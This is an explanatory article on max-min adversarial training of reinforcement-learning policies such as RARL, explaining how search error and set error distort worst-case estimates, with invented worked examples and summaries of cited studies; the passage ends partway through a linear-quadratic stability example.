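# Over-optimism and over-pessimism in max-min adversarial training of reinforcement-learning policies

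## What does max-min adversarial training do?

Max-min adversarial training is a way to make a reinforcement-learning policy robust to conditions that differ from those in training. A second learner, the adversary, disturbs the policy while it trains. The adversary gains whatever reward the policy loses, so it learns to produce harmful disturbances, and the policy has to improve under them. The method appeals to people who train robots in simulators, because no simulator models friction, mass and wind exactly.

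Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. One common test task is Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that walks in a vertical plane. It has seven rigid links and six motorised joints. At every time step, the *state* is a list of 17 numbers giving joint angles and velocities. The *action* is six numbers, one for the effort at each joint. The simulator computes the next state and a *reward*, a number that is higher when the robot moves forward and stays on its feet. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, and θ stands for all its adjustable weights. The learner that uses the policy is called the agent.

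Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

The agent aims for a high *return*, the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is somewhat below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the nominal return, which is the return with no disturbance.

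Now let something push the robot. In the Walker2D experiments of Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary applies a force to each foot at every step, four numbers in all. It has a policy network of its own, with weights φ, and takes the same 17 numbers as input. Whenever the agent receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. The return now depends on both sets of weights:

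R(θ, φ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the agent's reward at step t when policy θ moves the joints and adversary φ pushes the feet. E is the average over chance events such as the starting posture.

### The objective and its guarantee

Training then has the following objective, in the notation of Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*:

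max over θ of [ min over φ in Φ of R(θ, φ) ]

The adversary set Φ contains all the adversaries that training allows. For a fixed policy θ, the inner minimisation finds the adversary in Φ that gives the lowest return. The outer maximisation then changes θ to raise this lowest return.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the max-min choice differs from choosing the policy with the best average. The example has two policies and three possible disturbances.

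| | No push | Steady push | Push as the foot lands | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5,400 | 5,200 | 1,500 | 4,033 | 1,500 |
| Policy B | 4,000 | 3,900 | 3,700 | 3,867 | 3,700 |

Policy A has the higher average return, and its nominal return, when nothing pushes the walker, is 1,400 points higher than B's. B is still better under the max-min objective because its return never drops below 3,700.

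Let m(θ) be the lowest expected return of policy θ over the disturbances in Φ. By definition, R(θ, φ) ≥ m(θ) for every φ in Φ. As long as the disturbance belongs to Φ, this lower bound holds, and whoever deploys the policy doesn't need to estimate which disturbance will come or how often. Dong and colleagues give this bound as the reason to use the method where safety and predictability matter most. The bound applies only to the expected return, so a policy with a high m(θ) can still fall over on a particular walk.

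The order of "max" and "min" means that the agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then picks its reply with full knowledge of that policy. In some games, the order doesn't affect the result. A zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by deviating, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) relies on this fact. That result allows randomised policies. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) proved in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* that, for one kind of adversary, the two orders can give different values if both sides must use deterministic policies.

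### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, step by step

The best-known algorithm for this objective is Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced. It alternates between training the two networks.

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Let the robot walk many times while the adversary pushes, record the states, the agent's actions and the rewards, and adjust θ to raise the return. Do this for a set number of updates.
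3. Freeze the agent. Let the robot walk again, record the adversary's pushes with the negated rewards, and adjust φ so that the adversary's own return rises, which is to say that the agent's falls. Again, do this for a set number of updates.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until training ends.

Step 3 performs the inner minimisation and step 2 the outer maximisation. Other versions update the adversary first. Dong and colleagues, for example, train several adversaries at once and update them before the agent. Because the steps form a loop, the starting point matters little compared with how close step 3 comes to the true minimum before the agent's next update.

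When one side is frozen, training the other becomes an ordinary learning problem. A frozen agent is simply part of the adversary's environment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) formalises this for adversaries that falsify what the agent observes. A fixed policy and its environment merge into a new Markov decision process in which the adversary is the only decision-maker. The best policy in that process is the worst possible disturbance for the agent, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it. Pinto and colleagues trained both sides with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far a single update may move a policy.

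RARL trains the adversary repeatedly because an agent facing a fixed adversary could learn to handle only that adversary's particular behaviour. Older methods for such games solve the game exactly in each round, but the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of available actions. RARL instead takes a limited number of learning steps on each side and relies on the agent and adversary drifting towards the equilibrium.

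Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, each from a different random start, and compared them with policies trained without an adversary. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,854 on Walker2D, against 5,418 for the baseline. On HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, it scored 5,444 against 5,093. On Hopper and Swimmer, it scored about 1% lower than the baseline. These scores are nominal returns and do not measure m(θ). A second test comes closer to measuring m(θ). The researchers froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies held up better than the baseline in this test, and also when the researchers changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground.

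That last result needs explaining because the adversary never changed mass or friction during training. RARL is based on the idea that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. For example, higher friction than expected acts like a force at the foot against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands many forces should therefore withstand many modelling errors. This hypothesis is reasonable, and the mass and friction tests support it on those tasks, but it does not follow from the max-min bound, which covers only what lies in Φ.

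### What the adversary may control

The designer fixes Φ by deciding what the adversary can change and by how much. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, sorts disturbances by whether they enter through the agent's observations, its actions, or the environment. External forces and physical parameters both belong to the environment, but they lead to quite different choices of Φ.

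In RARL, the adversary applies forces to the robot, and Φ contains every rule for pushing that the adversary's network can represent and that stays within a maximum force. This maximum is the main setting. RARL is ordinary training when it is zero, and when it is too high, as Pinto and colleagues point out, the adversary can always stop the robot from walking and the agent learns nothing. Some limit is necessary because, as Lee and Lee (2026) note in *Taming the Adversary*, an unrestrained adversary can make the agent's losses arbitrarily large by pushing harder, which destabilises training.

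**Actions.** The adversary interferes with the agent's commands. Tessler and colleagues define two versions, each with a parameter α between 0 and 1. In the first, the adversary replaces the agent's action with probability α at each step, which resembles a sudden shove. In the second, it blends its action b into the agent's action a at every step, so the robot executes (1 − α)a + αb, which resembles a constant pull. α implicitly defines Φ. With α = 0.1 in the first version, Φ contains every way the adversary could choose actions on the steps it controls, which are one in ten on average.

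An adversary that attacks observations leaves the robot's real posture unchanged but gives the policy a false reading of it. For each true state s, the designer specifies a set B(s) of permitted readings, typically all those within a small distance of s, and Φ contains every rule that picks its readings from these sets. Even small errors can cause failures. In a grid-world example by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary repeatedly leads an otherwise optimal agent into a trap by shifting its apparent position by a single cell.

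**Physical parameters.** The adversary sets quantities such as the mass of the torso or the friction of the floor, and Φ is a range for each, such as a torso mass within 20% of standard. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) compares these methods with force-based ones and notes that they usually hold the parameters constant within an episode (one walk, from start to end). The adversary therefore has to choose the torso's mass before the walk begins and cannot time a disturbance during it.

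*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) covers all these cases with one statement, in which the adversary may act on any component of the decision process, within an uncertainty set whose radius caps the size of the disturbance. The common form can mislead, because a radius in newtons and a radius in sensor error are unrelated, so a lower bound for pushes of up to a certain force doesn't guarantee anything about a faulty sensor.

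### Origins in robust control

The idea is older than deep learning. Control engineers have long designed controllers for machines whose exact behaviour they do not know, and H-infinity control is their standard theory for it. It judges a controller by a worst-case ratio: over all possible non-zero disturbances, the largest value of

(sum of squared output errors) / (sum of squared disturbances)

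A controller with a small ratio keeps the error small relative to the disturbance, whatever the disturbance's shape. Finding such a controller is a game in which one side picks the control and the other picks the disturbance.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Morimoto and Doya applied this game to learning by trial and error. They treated modelling error as a disturbance, as RARL does, and observed that treating such errors as independent random noise may not be valid, because they can be strongly correlated. In their system, an actor controls, a disturber interferes, and a critic estimates the value of each state. The actor gets a bonus for withstanding the disturbance, which grows with the disturbance's size and is used instead of a cap. The disturber therefore gains only from pushes that do more damage than the bonus offsets. If the bonus is too small, the problem has no suitable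 solution.

In one test of the method, a robust controller and a standard controller learned to swing up a pendulum with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. Only the robust controller could also swing up a 3 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.3, but the standard controller needed fewer swings under the training conditions.

A second line of work, from operations research, studies the *robust Markov decision process*, a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are not known exactly. The agent maximises its return under the worst candidate in an uncertainty set of possible probabilities, which corresponds to Φ. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the model back to 1973 and illustrates it with a three-state process. From the start state, one of two actions leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth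 0, and both states lead back to the start. The adversary decides once, in advance, which action is the good one. An agent that always picks the first action with probability x reaches the good state with probability x or 1 − x, depending on the adversary's choice. Its worst case is the smaller of the two, so its best choice is x = ½. With γ = 0.9, its return is then about 2.4, whereas an agent that knew the good action would get 4.7. An agent with a memory gets 4.3, because its first move shows it which action is good.

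The example depends on an adversary that cannot change the probabilities it has chosen. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguished this case from one in which the adversary, which they call nature, may choose new probabilities at every step. The second adversary is at least as harmful as the first, and the problem is easier to compute. They showed how to solve the inner problem to any chosen accuracy with little more computation than the ordinary calculation requires, provided there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets have a suitable shape.

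The kinds of adversary described above fit this model to different degrees. Tessler and colleagues proved that their takeover adversary is a special case of a robust Markov decision process. An adversary that alters observations fits less well, because it hides the true state from the agent without changing the transition probabilities.

### The two assumptions behind the guarantee

The first assumption behind the lower bound m(θ) is that training finds the minimum. This assumption was safe in Nilim and El Ghaoui's small, well-structured problems, but it does not hold in general. Grand-Clément shows that for some uncertainty sets, deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return is below a given number is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. RARL replaces the exact minimum with the return under the adversary it has learned so far. The policy does get this return under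 one member of Φ, but its return under another member may be lower.

The other assumption is that Φ matches the world. Grand-Clément states that when a designer estimates Φ from data, the policy achieves its guaranteed return with at least the probability that Φ contains the true model. This favours large sets, but every disturbance in Φ, including those that will never occur, can lower the minimum that the agent has to raise. Dong and colleagues identify both weak points, which are that the minimum is hard to find and the set is easy to choose badly. These problems push a policy's apparent safety in opposite directions.

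## What are the two errors, and do they cancel out?

For each policy it considers, max-min training estimates the worst case as R(θ, φ̂), the return under the adversary φ̂ that the search found. Whoever deploys the policy instead needs p(θ), the lowest return over the plausible set P, which holds the disturbances that could occur where the policy will be used. As before, m(θ) is the lowest return over the adversary set Φ.

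Two errors separate the estimate from p(θ):

search error = R(θ, φ̂) − m(θ)

set error = p(θ) − m(θ)

The search error is never negative, because φ̂ belongs to Φ and no member of Φ gives a return below m(θ). The set error is never negative as long as Φ contains P, because adding disturbances to a set can only lower the minimum or leave it alone. Subtract the set error from the search error, and m(θ) drops out:

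R(θ, φ̂) − p(θ) = search error − set error

Suppose a policy's lowest return is 30 over Φ and 45 over P, and the search finds an adversary against which the policy's return is 50. The search error is 50 − 30 = 20 and the set error is 45 − 30 = 15, so the estimate of 50 is 5 too high. If the search error were 15, the two errors would cancel and the estimate would be exactly right, even though the search had missed the worst adversary in Φ and the lowest return over Φ was below the lowest over P.

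Search error leads to over-optimism, a false belief that a policy's worst case is better than it is. Set error leads to over-pessimism, which results in a bad choice of policy because the agent gives up return in plausible conditions to guard against implausible ones. An over-pessimistic policy can achieve at least the worst-case return estimated in training and still be a poor policy to deploy.

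Search error disappears when a program can check every option. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) studies an agent whose observations may be false. The agent considers the true states that could have produced an observation, finds each action's lowest estimated value over those states, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. In a small grid world, the program checks every candidate state, so it finds the exact minimum of the estimated values. When positions are continuous, it checks only a 3-by-3 lattice of points. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it checks 16 points in a four-dimensional box. A worse state may lie between the checked points, in which case the minimum the program finds is too high.

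The set error can turn negative if Φ leaves out something plausible. For example, if a designer never lets the adversary push sideways and the robot then works in a crosswind, even an exact search over Φ can overestimate the plausible worst case. A better search also won't help when attacks are too weak to produce meaningful robustness, a problem Schott and colleagues point out. The remedy in both cases is to change Φ.

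### Four policies and four kinds of weather

A designer has to choose one of four policies for an outdoor walking robot. The returns below are invented. The hard-to-find gust does occur at the site, but it does damage only if it hits at a particular moment in the robot's stride, so a search can easily miss it. The impossible gust is stronger than any wind the site could have.

| Policy | No disturbance | Gust | Hard-to-find gust | Impossible gust | Lowest plausible return |
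|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 85 | 65 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Crouched | 40 | 38 | 36 | 30 | 36 |
| Braced | 45 | 44 | 12 | 35 | 12 |

Training picks the policy with the highest estimated worst case. That estimate depends on which columns the adversary may use and which of them the search finds.

| Training | Fast | Balanced | Crouched | Braced | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
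| Exact search, plausible columns only | 10 | 60 | 36 | 12 | Balanced |
| Search misses the hard-to-find gust | 70 | 65 | 38 | 44 | Fast |
| Φ includes the impossible gust, exact search | 0 | 5 | 30 | 12 | Crouched |
| Both mistakes | 0 | 5 | 30 | 35 | Braced |

Without errors, training picks Balanced, which never drops below 60 in plausible weather. If the search misses the hard-to-find gust, Fast looks best because its estimated worst case is 70, but its true worst case is 10. This is over-optimism without the other error, and the robot performs well until the missed gust arrives.

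Adding the impossible gust by itself causes over-pessimism. Balanced scores 5 in that gust and Crouched scores 30, so training selects Crouched. In plausible weather Crouched always scores at least 36, slightly above its estimated worst case of 30, so testing it alone would reveal no failure. The loss is visible only in comparison with Balanced, which scores 45 points more on a calm day and 24 more in the hard-to-find gust.

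When a designer makes both mistakes, training picks Braced rather than Balanced, even though one mistake inflates the estimates and the other deflates them. Braced is almost as slow as Crouched on a calm day and almost as fragile as Fast in the hard-to-find gust, and Balanced beats it in every plausible condition. The impossible gust rules out Fast and Balanced, leaving Braced and Crouched. Crouched is clearly safer, but the difference shows only in the hard-to-find gust, which the search missed.

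### Why the errors do not reliably cancel

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) named the two errors in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*. They attribute over-optimism to the complexity of the worst-case optimisation problem and over-pessimism to a choice of adversaries that includes implausible scenarios. They observe that the two "do not balance out each other" and propose optimising over a distribution of adversaries instead of a single worst one.

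The invented example shows one way this can happen. Here are the errors for each policy when training makes both mistakes:

| Policy | Search error | Set error | Estimate minus lowest plausible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Balanced | 0 | 55 | −55 |
| Crouched | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Braced | 23 | 0 | +23 |

The errors fall on different policies. Averaged over all four, the estimates are 12 points too low, so training as a whole looks pessimistic. But only one policy is deployed, and its estimate is 23 points too high.

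A short derivation makes the point general. Let θ\* be the policy with the best plausible worst case, and θ̂ the policy that training picks because it has the highest estimate. Each estimate equals p(θ) plus the search error minus the set error. Since the estimate for θ̂ is at least as high as the one for θ\*,

p(θ\*) − p(θ̂) ≤ [search error of θ̂ − search error of θ\*] + [set error of θ\* − set error of θ̂]

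The left side is how much worse the chosen policy does than the best one in the plausible worst case. If Φ contains P, none of the four errors is negative, so this gap is at most the search error of the chosen policy plus the set error of the best one. One error is subtracted from the other in a single policy's estimate, but the two can add up in the choice between policies. In the example, the bound is 23 + 55 = 78, and the actual gap is 60 − 12 = 48.

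The derivation also shows that training would rank the policies correctly if the search error minus the set error were the same for every policy, because all the estimates would shift by the same amount. An accurate estimate for one policy isn't enough. Suppose the search is exact except against Crouched, where it returns the hard-to-find gust and misses the impossible one. Crouched's search error and set error are then both 6, so its estimate of 36 equals its plausible worst case. The other estimates are 0, 5 and 12, so training picks Crouched. Checking Crouched would confirm its estimate exactly, but Balanced, with a plausible worst case of 60, would still be the better choice.

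The two errors can cancel completely. If the search missed only the impossible gust, the search error would equal the set error for all four policies, and training would pick Balanced. A weak adversary could therefore help in principle, by missing exactly those disturbances that cannot happen. One might expect some cancellation, since a gust that has to arrive within a few milliseconds of a footfall is both hard for a search to find and rare in nature.

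It seems unwise to rely on the two errors cancelling out. The adversary is rewarded only for the harm it does, so nothing in its training steers it away from implausible disturbances. Many of these are also easy to find, because pushing as hard as the limit allows doesn't require precise timing. A gust that can occur still belongs to P, even if it is rare.

If the errors cancelled only on average over the candidate policies, the estimates would be unbiased, but choosing the policy with the highest estimate would reintroduce a bias. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to belong to an option whose error was favourable. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, which appears on the Effective Altruism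 Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

If three policies all had a plausible worst case of 50, and the net errors in their estimates were independent and normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the policy with the highest estimate would on average appear to have a worst case of 58.5. Real training compares far more than three candidates, and their errors are correlated because neighbouring policies behave alike, so the size of the overestimate will differ, but training still favours policies whose worst case is overestimated. An update can raise the estimate by making the robot steadier or by making its weakness harder for the current adversary to find, and the training score doesn't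 show which happened.

### Slow and fragile policies in experiments

Results like Braced's do occur. In their 2023 experiments, Dong and colleagues tested trained Walker2D policies without disturbance and then against new adversaries. They trained these adversaries from ten random starts to attack each frozen policy. The scores are normalised returns.

| Training method | No disturbance | Worst adversary |
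|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| RARL, one adversary | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Random draws from a group of adversaries | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The policies in the bottom row lost about half of their nominal return and gained no protection. RARL's policy looks more like Fast, since it kept its nominal return but did no better against a new adversary than an ordinarily trained policy. Pinto and colleagues reported a more favourable result for RARL in their own version of this test.

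The table doesn't establish the cause. Training against random draws maximises an average instead of a minimum, and the policies may simply have learned to walk badly. The worst-adversary scores also vary a lot, with reported spreads between 0.12 and 0.26, so the differences in that column mean little. The pattern also doesn't hold on Hopper, where training against random draws scored 0.84 without disturbance and 0.70 against the worst adversary, compared with 0.78 and 0.42 for ordinary training. But the Walker2D result does show that caution, in the sense of a low nominal return, is no evidence of safety, so a designer can't conclude that a slow policy gave up speed for robustness.

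### Other meanings of "optimism" and "pessimism"

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "optimism" and "pessimism" usually refer to deliberate design choices, so a paper with "pessimistic" in its title may not be about over-pessimism. For example, the Q-learning method above is pessimistic in that it takes the lowest value over candidate states. This is the max-min principle itself, and calling it pessimistic doesn't imply that the set was chosen wrongly.

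An agent that learns by trial and error has to decide when to try actions it knows little about. A standard method is to add a bonus to the estimated value of those actions, so that they look attractive until the agent has tried them. *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) states the property that makes this work. With high probability, in every episode and for every state and action, the best policy's estimated value, including the bonus, is at least its true value.

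This kind of optimism corrects itself, because the agent tries the overrated action and collects data about it, which shrinks the bonus. Search error has no built-in correction, because as long as the adversary keeps missing a disturbance, the agent gets no data about it and the estimate stays too high. The adversary in that paper also differs from the one in RARL. It varies the rewards, and the proof requires that its choices not depend on the agent's past states and actions, whereas RARL's adversary reacts to the robot's state at every step.

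Pessimism is a standard principle in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data without trying new actions. If the recordings contain few examples of an action, its estimated value may be far too high by chance, so the algorithm lowers it. The agent then prefers behaviour that the data cover well. Lowering the value too much reduces return, much as set error does, but offline pessimism responds to a lack of data, whereas set error comes from the designer allowing disturbances that cannot occur. Some offline methods use pessimism to guard against both thin data and a mismatch between the recorded environment and the real one.

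The meanings are easiest to confuse when an algorithm explores while facing an adversary. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) combines the max-min objective with exploration based on upper confidence bounds, which are the highest values still credible given the data so far. The algorithm learns a model of the environment and separates uncertainty that more data can reduce from randomness that remains however much data it collects.

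*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) presents a related algorithm that computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the return for the same agent and the same adversary. Its learned model predicts the next state with a margin of uncertainty. For example, if the model predicts a speed of 2.0 with a margin of 0.3, every speed from 1.7 to 2.3 is a candidate. The optimistic estimate assumes the candidates that lead to the highest return, and the pessimistic estimate assumes those that lead to the lowest. The gap between the two estimates measures uncertainty about the environment. It doesn't show whether a more harmful adversary exists, which is the search error, or whether this adversary could ever occur, which bears on the set error.

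In cooperative multi-agent learning, optimism can also mean risk-seeking. *Optimism As Risk-seeking In Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and Ozdaglar, 2025) notes that cautious agents often settle on a joint behaviour that is worse than one they could reach, and that optimism can help them cooperate. Risk-seeking agents give extra weight to good outcomes by design, whereas a max-min policy becomes over-optimistic when the search for bad outcomes misses one.

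## Why does a gradient-trained adversary miss the worst case?

Gradient descent trains the adversary in small steps. Each step estimates how slight changes to the adversary's weights would change the agent's return, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the return fastest. Training stops where no small change lowers the return further, which may be far from the minimum over Φ.

### A landscape with two valleys

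Suppose the adversary has a single weight φ, which sets the moment in a walker's stride at which it pushes. The left foot lands near φ = −1, the right foot lands near φ = 1, and Φ contains every value from −1.5 to 1.5. In this invented example, the agent's return is

R(φ) = (φ² − 1)² + 0.5φ

The squared term makes a push harmful when a foot lands and fairly harmless in between. The 0.5φ term makes the left footfall weaker than the right. The curve has one valley at φ ≈ 0.930, where the return is 0.483, and a deeper one at φ ≈ −1.057, where it is −0.515. A ridge at φ ≈ 0.127 separates them.

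Gradient descent repeatedly replaces φ with φ − ηR′(φ), where η is a small step size and R′(φ) = 4φ³ − 4φ + 0.5 is the slope. At φ = 0.5 the slope is −1, so with η = 0.05 the adversary moves to 0.55 and the return drops from 0.81 to 0.76. The adversary keeps moving right until it reaches 0.930, where the slope is zero. Every start above 0.127 (46% of the range) ends there.

The search error is then 0.483 − (−0.515) = 0.998. Because the search error is never negative, a stuck adversary can only overstate the worst-case return, apart from sampling noise in the measured return. The adversary cannot detect the mistake from the curve near φ = 0.930, because the slope is zero there and the curve rises on both sides, as it does at the true minimum. The nearest φ with a lower return is about −0.41, on the far side of the ridge. Dong and colleagues give this problem as the main difficulty of the inner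 minimisation, since the return is often highly non-convex in φ and can have many valleys. A few restarts would solve the one-dimensional case, but they may not be enough for a network with thousands of weights.

### What a stuck adversary teaches the agent

To see the effect on the policy, give the agent a weight θ that makes the left footfall steadier at the expense of the right:

R(θ, φ) = (φ² − 1)² + (0.5 − θ)φ

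Setting θ = 0 gives the landscape above. The best choice is θ = 0.5, which makes the two footfalls equally robust and raises the lowest return m(θ) to 0.

To improve m(θ), the agent needs its slope. If R is smooth in θ, Φ is closed and bounded, and a single disturbance φ\* gives the minimum, then by Danskin's theorem the slope of m at θ equals the slope of R with respect to θ, with φ held fixed at φ\*. The minimising disturbance shifts a little when θ changes, but the return is flat in φ at the minimum, so a small shift has almost no effect.

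In the example, the slope of R with respect to θ is −φ. At θ = 0, the true minimiser is φ = −1.057, so the slope is +1.057 and the agent should raise θ. An adversary stuck at φ = 0.930 gives a slope of −0.930, so the agent lowers θ, which raises R at φ = 0.930 but reduces it at the true minimiser.

| θ | Return under the stuck adversary | True lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.483 | −0.515 |
| −0.5 | 0.927 | −1.056 |
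| −1 | 1.309 | −1.621 |

The training score rises throughout while the true worst case gets worse.

A stuck adversary can also leave the agent with no gradient to learn from. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a learner with weight θ suffers a loss of max(θx, 0)² and the attacker picks x between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the strongest attack is x = 1, and gradient descent on the loss there shrinks θ. But the loss is also flat in x at x = 0. If the attacker stops there, the loss and its gradient with respect to θ are both zero, so the learner doesn't change θ.

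*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used Danskin's theorem to justify adversarial training of image classifiers, while acknowledging that gradient attacks reach only local optima. It argued that a local optimum is the global optimum within some smaller region, so the gradient still improves the model against attacks from that region. The walker likewise becomes more robust to pushes with φ above 0.127, but the left footfall lies outside that region. The paper's image experiments suggested that the approximation was good enough to solve the training problem reliably, but they do not settle whether the same holds for a walker, whose adversary has to plan over many steps and estimate its gradients by trial and error.

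Even the gradient at a true minimiser can mislead the agent if there are other minimisers. At θ = 0.5, pushes at φ = −1 and φ = 1 are equally harmful. Following the gradient at φ = −1 raises θ, but this weakens the right footfall, so m(θ) falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the earlier claim that following the gradient at any optimal attack improves the worst case, and shows that a smaller learning rate does not help. Such ties should be common in max-min training, because the agent keeps strengthening its weakest point until another is equally weak. The agent can also get stuck, which *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes to the strongest adversaries distorting its optimisation landscape.

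### Noise, exploration and the number of updates

So far the adversary has followed its exact gradient. In practice it estimates the gradient from recorded walks. Dong and colleagues point out that the return is a single number, while its gradient has one component for every weight of the adversary. A small network with 17 inputs, 64 hidden units and four outputs has 1,412 weights. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and each component of the estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined error then has a length of about 0.1 × √1,412 ≈ 3.8, and the estimate points roughly 75 degrees away from the true direction. Halving the error takes four times as many walks. Noise occasionally helps by moving the adversary out of a shallow valley, but mostly it slows the search, so the agent updates before the adversary has reached the bottom of any valley.

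A reinforcement-learning adversary also learns only from the disturbances it tries. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RARL's adversary is Gaussian, so it draws each disturbance from a bell curve centered on its current mean. If that mean were φ = 0.930 and the standard deviation were 0.1, the adversary would need a draw more than 13 standard deviations from the mean to find a lower return.

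Harmful sequences are even harder to find. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) contrast a short-sighted adversary, which only keeps the agent from its best action at the current step, with one that leads the agent step by step into a trap. Suppose the trap requires ten pushes in the same direction, and the adversary tries left and right equally often. It will then make all ten correct pushes once in 1,024 attempts on average, and if nine correct pushes do no harm, it learns nothing from the failed attempts.

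Zhang, Chen and colleagues saw the effect of this kind of gap on two simulated runners, Ant and HalfCheetah. A strong earlier attack on the observations made the runners stop, which cut their returns to less than a tenth of normal but left them positive. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning made them run backwards, and their returns became strongly negative. A tester using only the earlier attack could have mistaken standing still for the worst case.

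The number of adversary updates matters because the minimum moves whenever the agent changes. Near the deeper valley of the example, with a step size of 0.01, one adversary update closes about 9% of the remaining distance to the minimum, and ten updates close about 63%. If the agent changes after every adversary update, it always trains against an adversary that has not reached the current minimum. More adversary updates per agent update can close this gap, but an adversary in the wrong valley, at 0.930, stays there however long it trains.

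Training the adversary more can make the final policy less robust. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) observes that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. An adversary that is too strong destabilises the system and biases the data that the agent collects. No ratio of adversary to agent updates therefore suits every task.

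### Two learners chasing each other

Suppose training continues in the walker example, and the adversary always descends to the bottom of its current valley before the agent takes a small step. With the adversary in the right-hand valley, the agent keeps lowering θ. At θ ≈ −1.04 that valley disappears, the adversary slides into the left-hand one, and the return drops from 1.33 to −1.67. The agent now raises θ. It passes the best value, 0.5, but the adversary is still in the left-hand valley, so the agent continues to θ ≈ 2.04, where that valley disappears and the adversary slides back into the right-hand one. Training passes the best policy twice in each cycle but never settles on it, so the policy the designer gets depends on when training stops.

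Training can cycle even when the return has no misleading valleys. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives an example that amounts to a return of −(θ − φ)², where the agent sets θ and the adversary sets φ, both between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes the return by matching φ, and the adversary minimizes it by moving as far from θ as possible. The agent's best choice is θ = 0.5, which guarantees a return of at least −0.25. But if the two sides alternate best responses, the adversary moves to one end, the agent follows, the adversary moves to the other end, and the cycle repeats forever. Each time the agent reaches an end, its worst-case return is −1. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best responses can also fail to converge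 for a simple linear classifier, even though the game has a unique, robust equilibrium.

One remedy is to average θ over a full cycle, which gives exactly 0.5 in the walker example. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* uses a steadier update rule from online learning, whose average converges to the equilibrium under suitable assumptions. But averaging a neural network's weights does not generally average its behaviour, and the paper describes proving convergence for its deep-learning version as an open challenge.

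### Instability in linear-quadratic systems

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) tests RARL's alternating updates without false equilibria or gradient noise. It uses linear-quadratic systems, a standard model in control engineering in which the next state is a linear function of the current one and costs are quadratic. Under standard conditions, every point where both gradients vanish is an equilibrium, so the learners cannot stop at a false one. Both learners also receive exact gradients.

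In their one-dimensional example, the state x is a deviation from a target and evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = 2.7xₜ − 0.45uₜ − 0.15wₜ

The agent chooses u = −Kx and the adversary chooses w = −Lx, so each step multiplies the deviation x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The agent minimises the sum of x² + u² − 2.0736w² over all steps. The last term penalises the adversary for using a large w, which is otherwise unlimited. The equilibrium is at K ≈ −5.50 and L ≈ 0.88.

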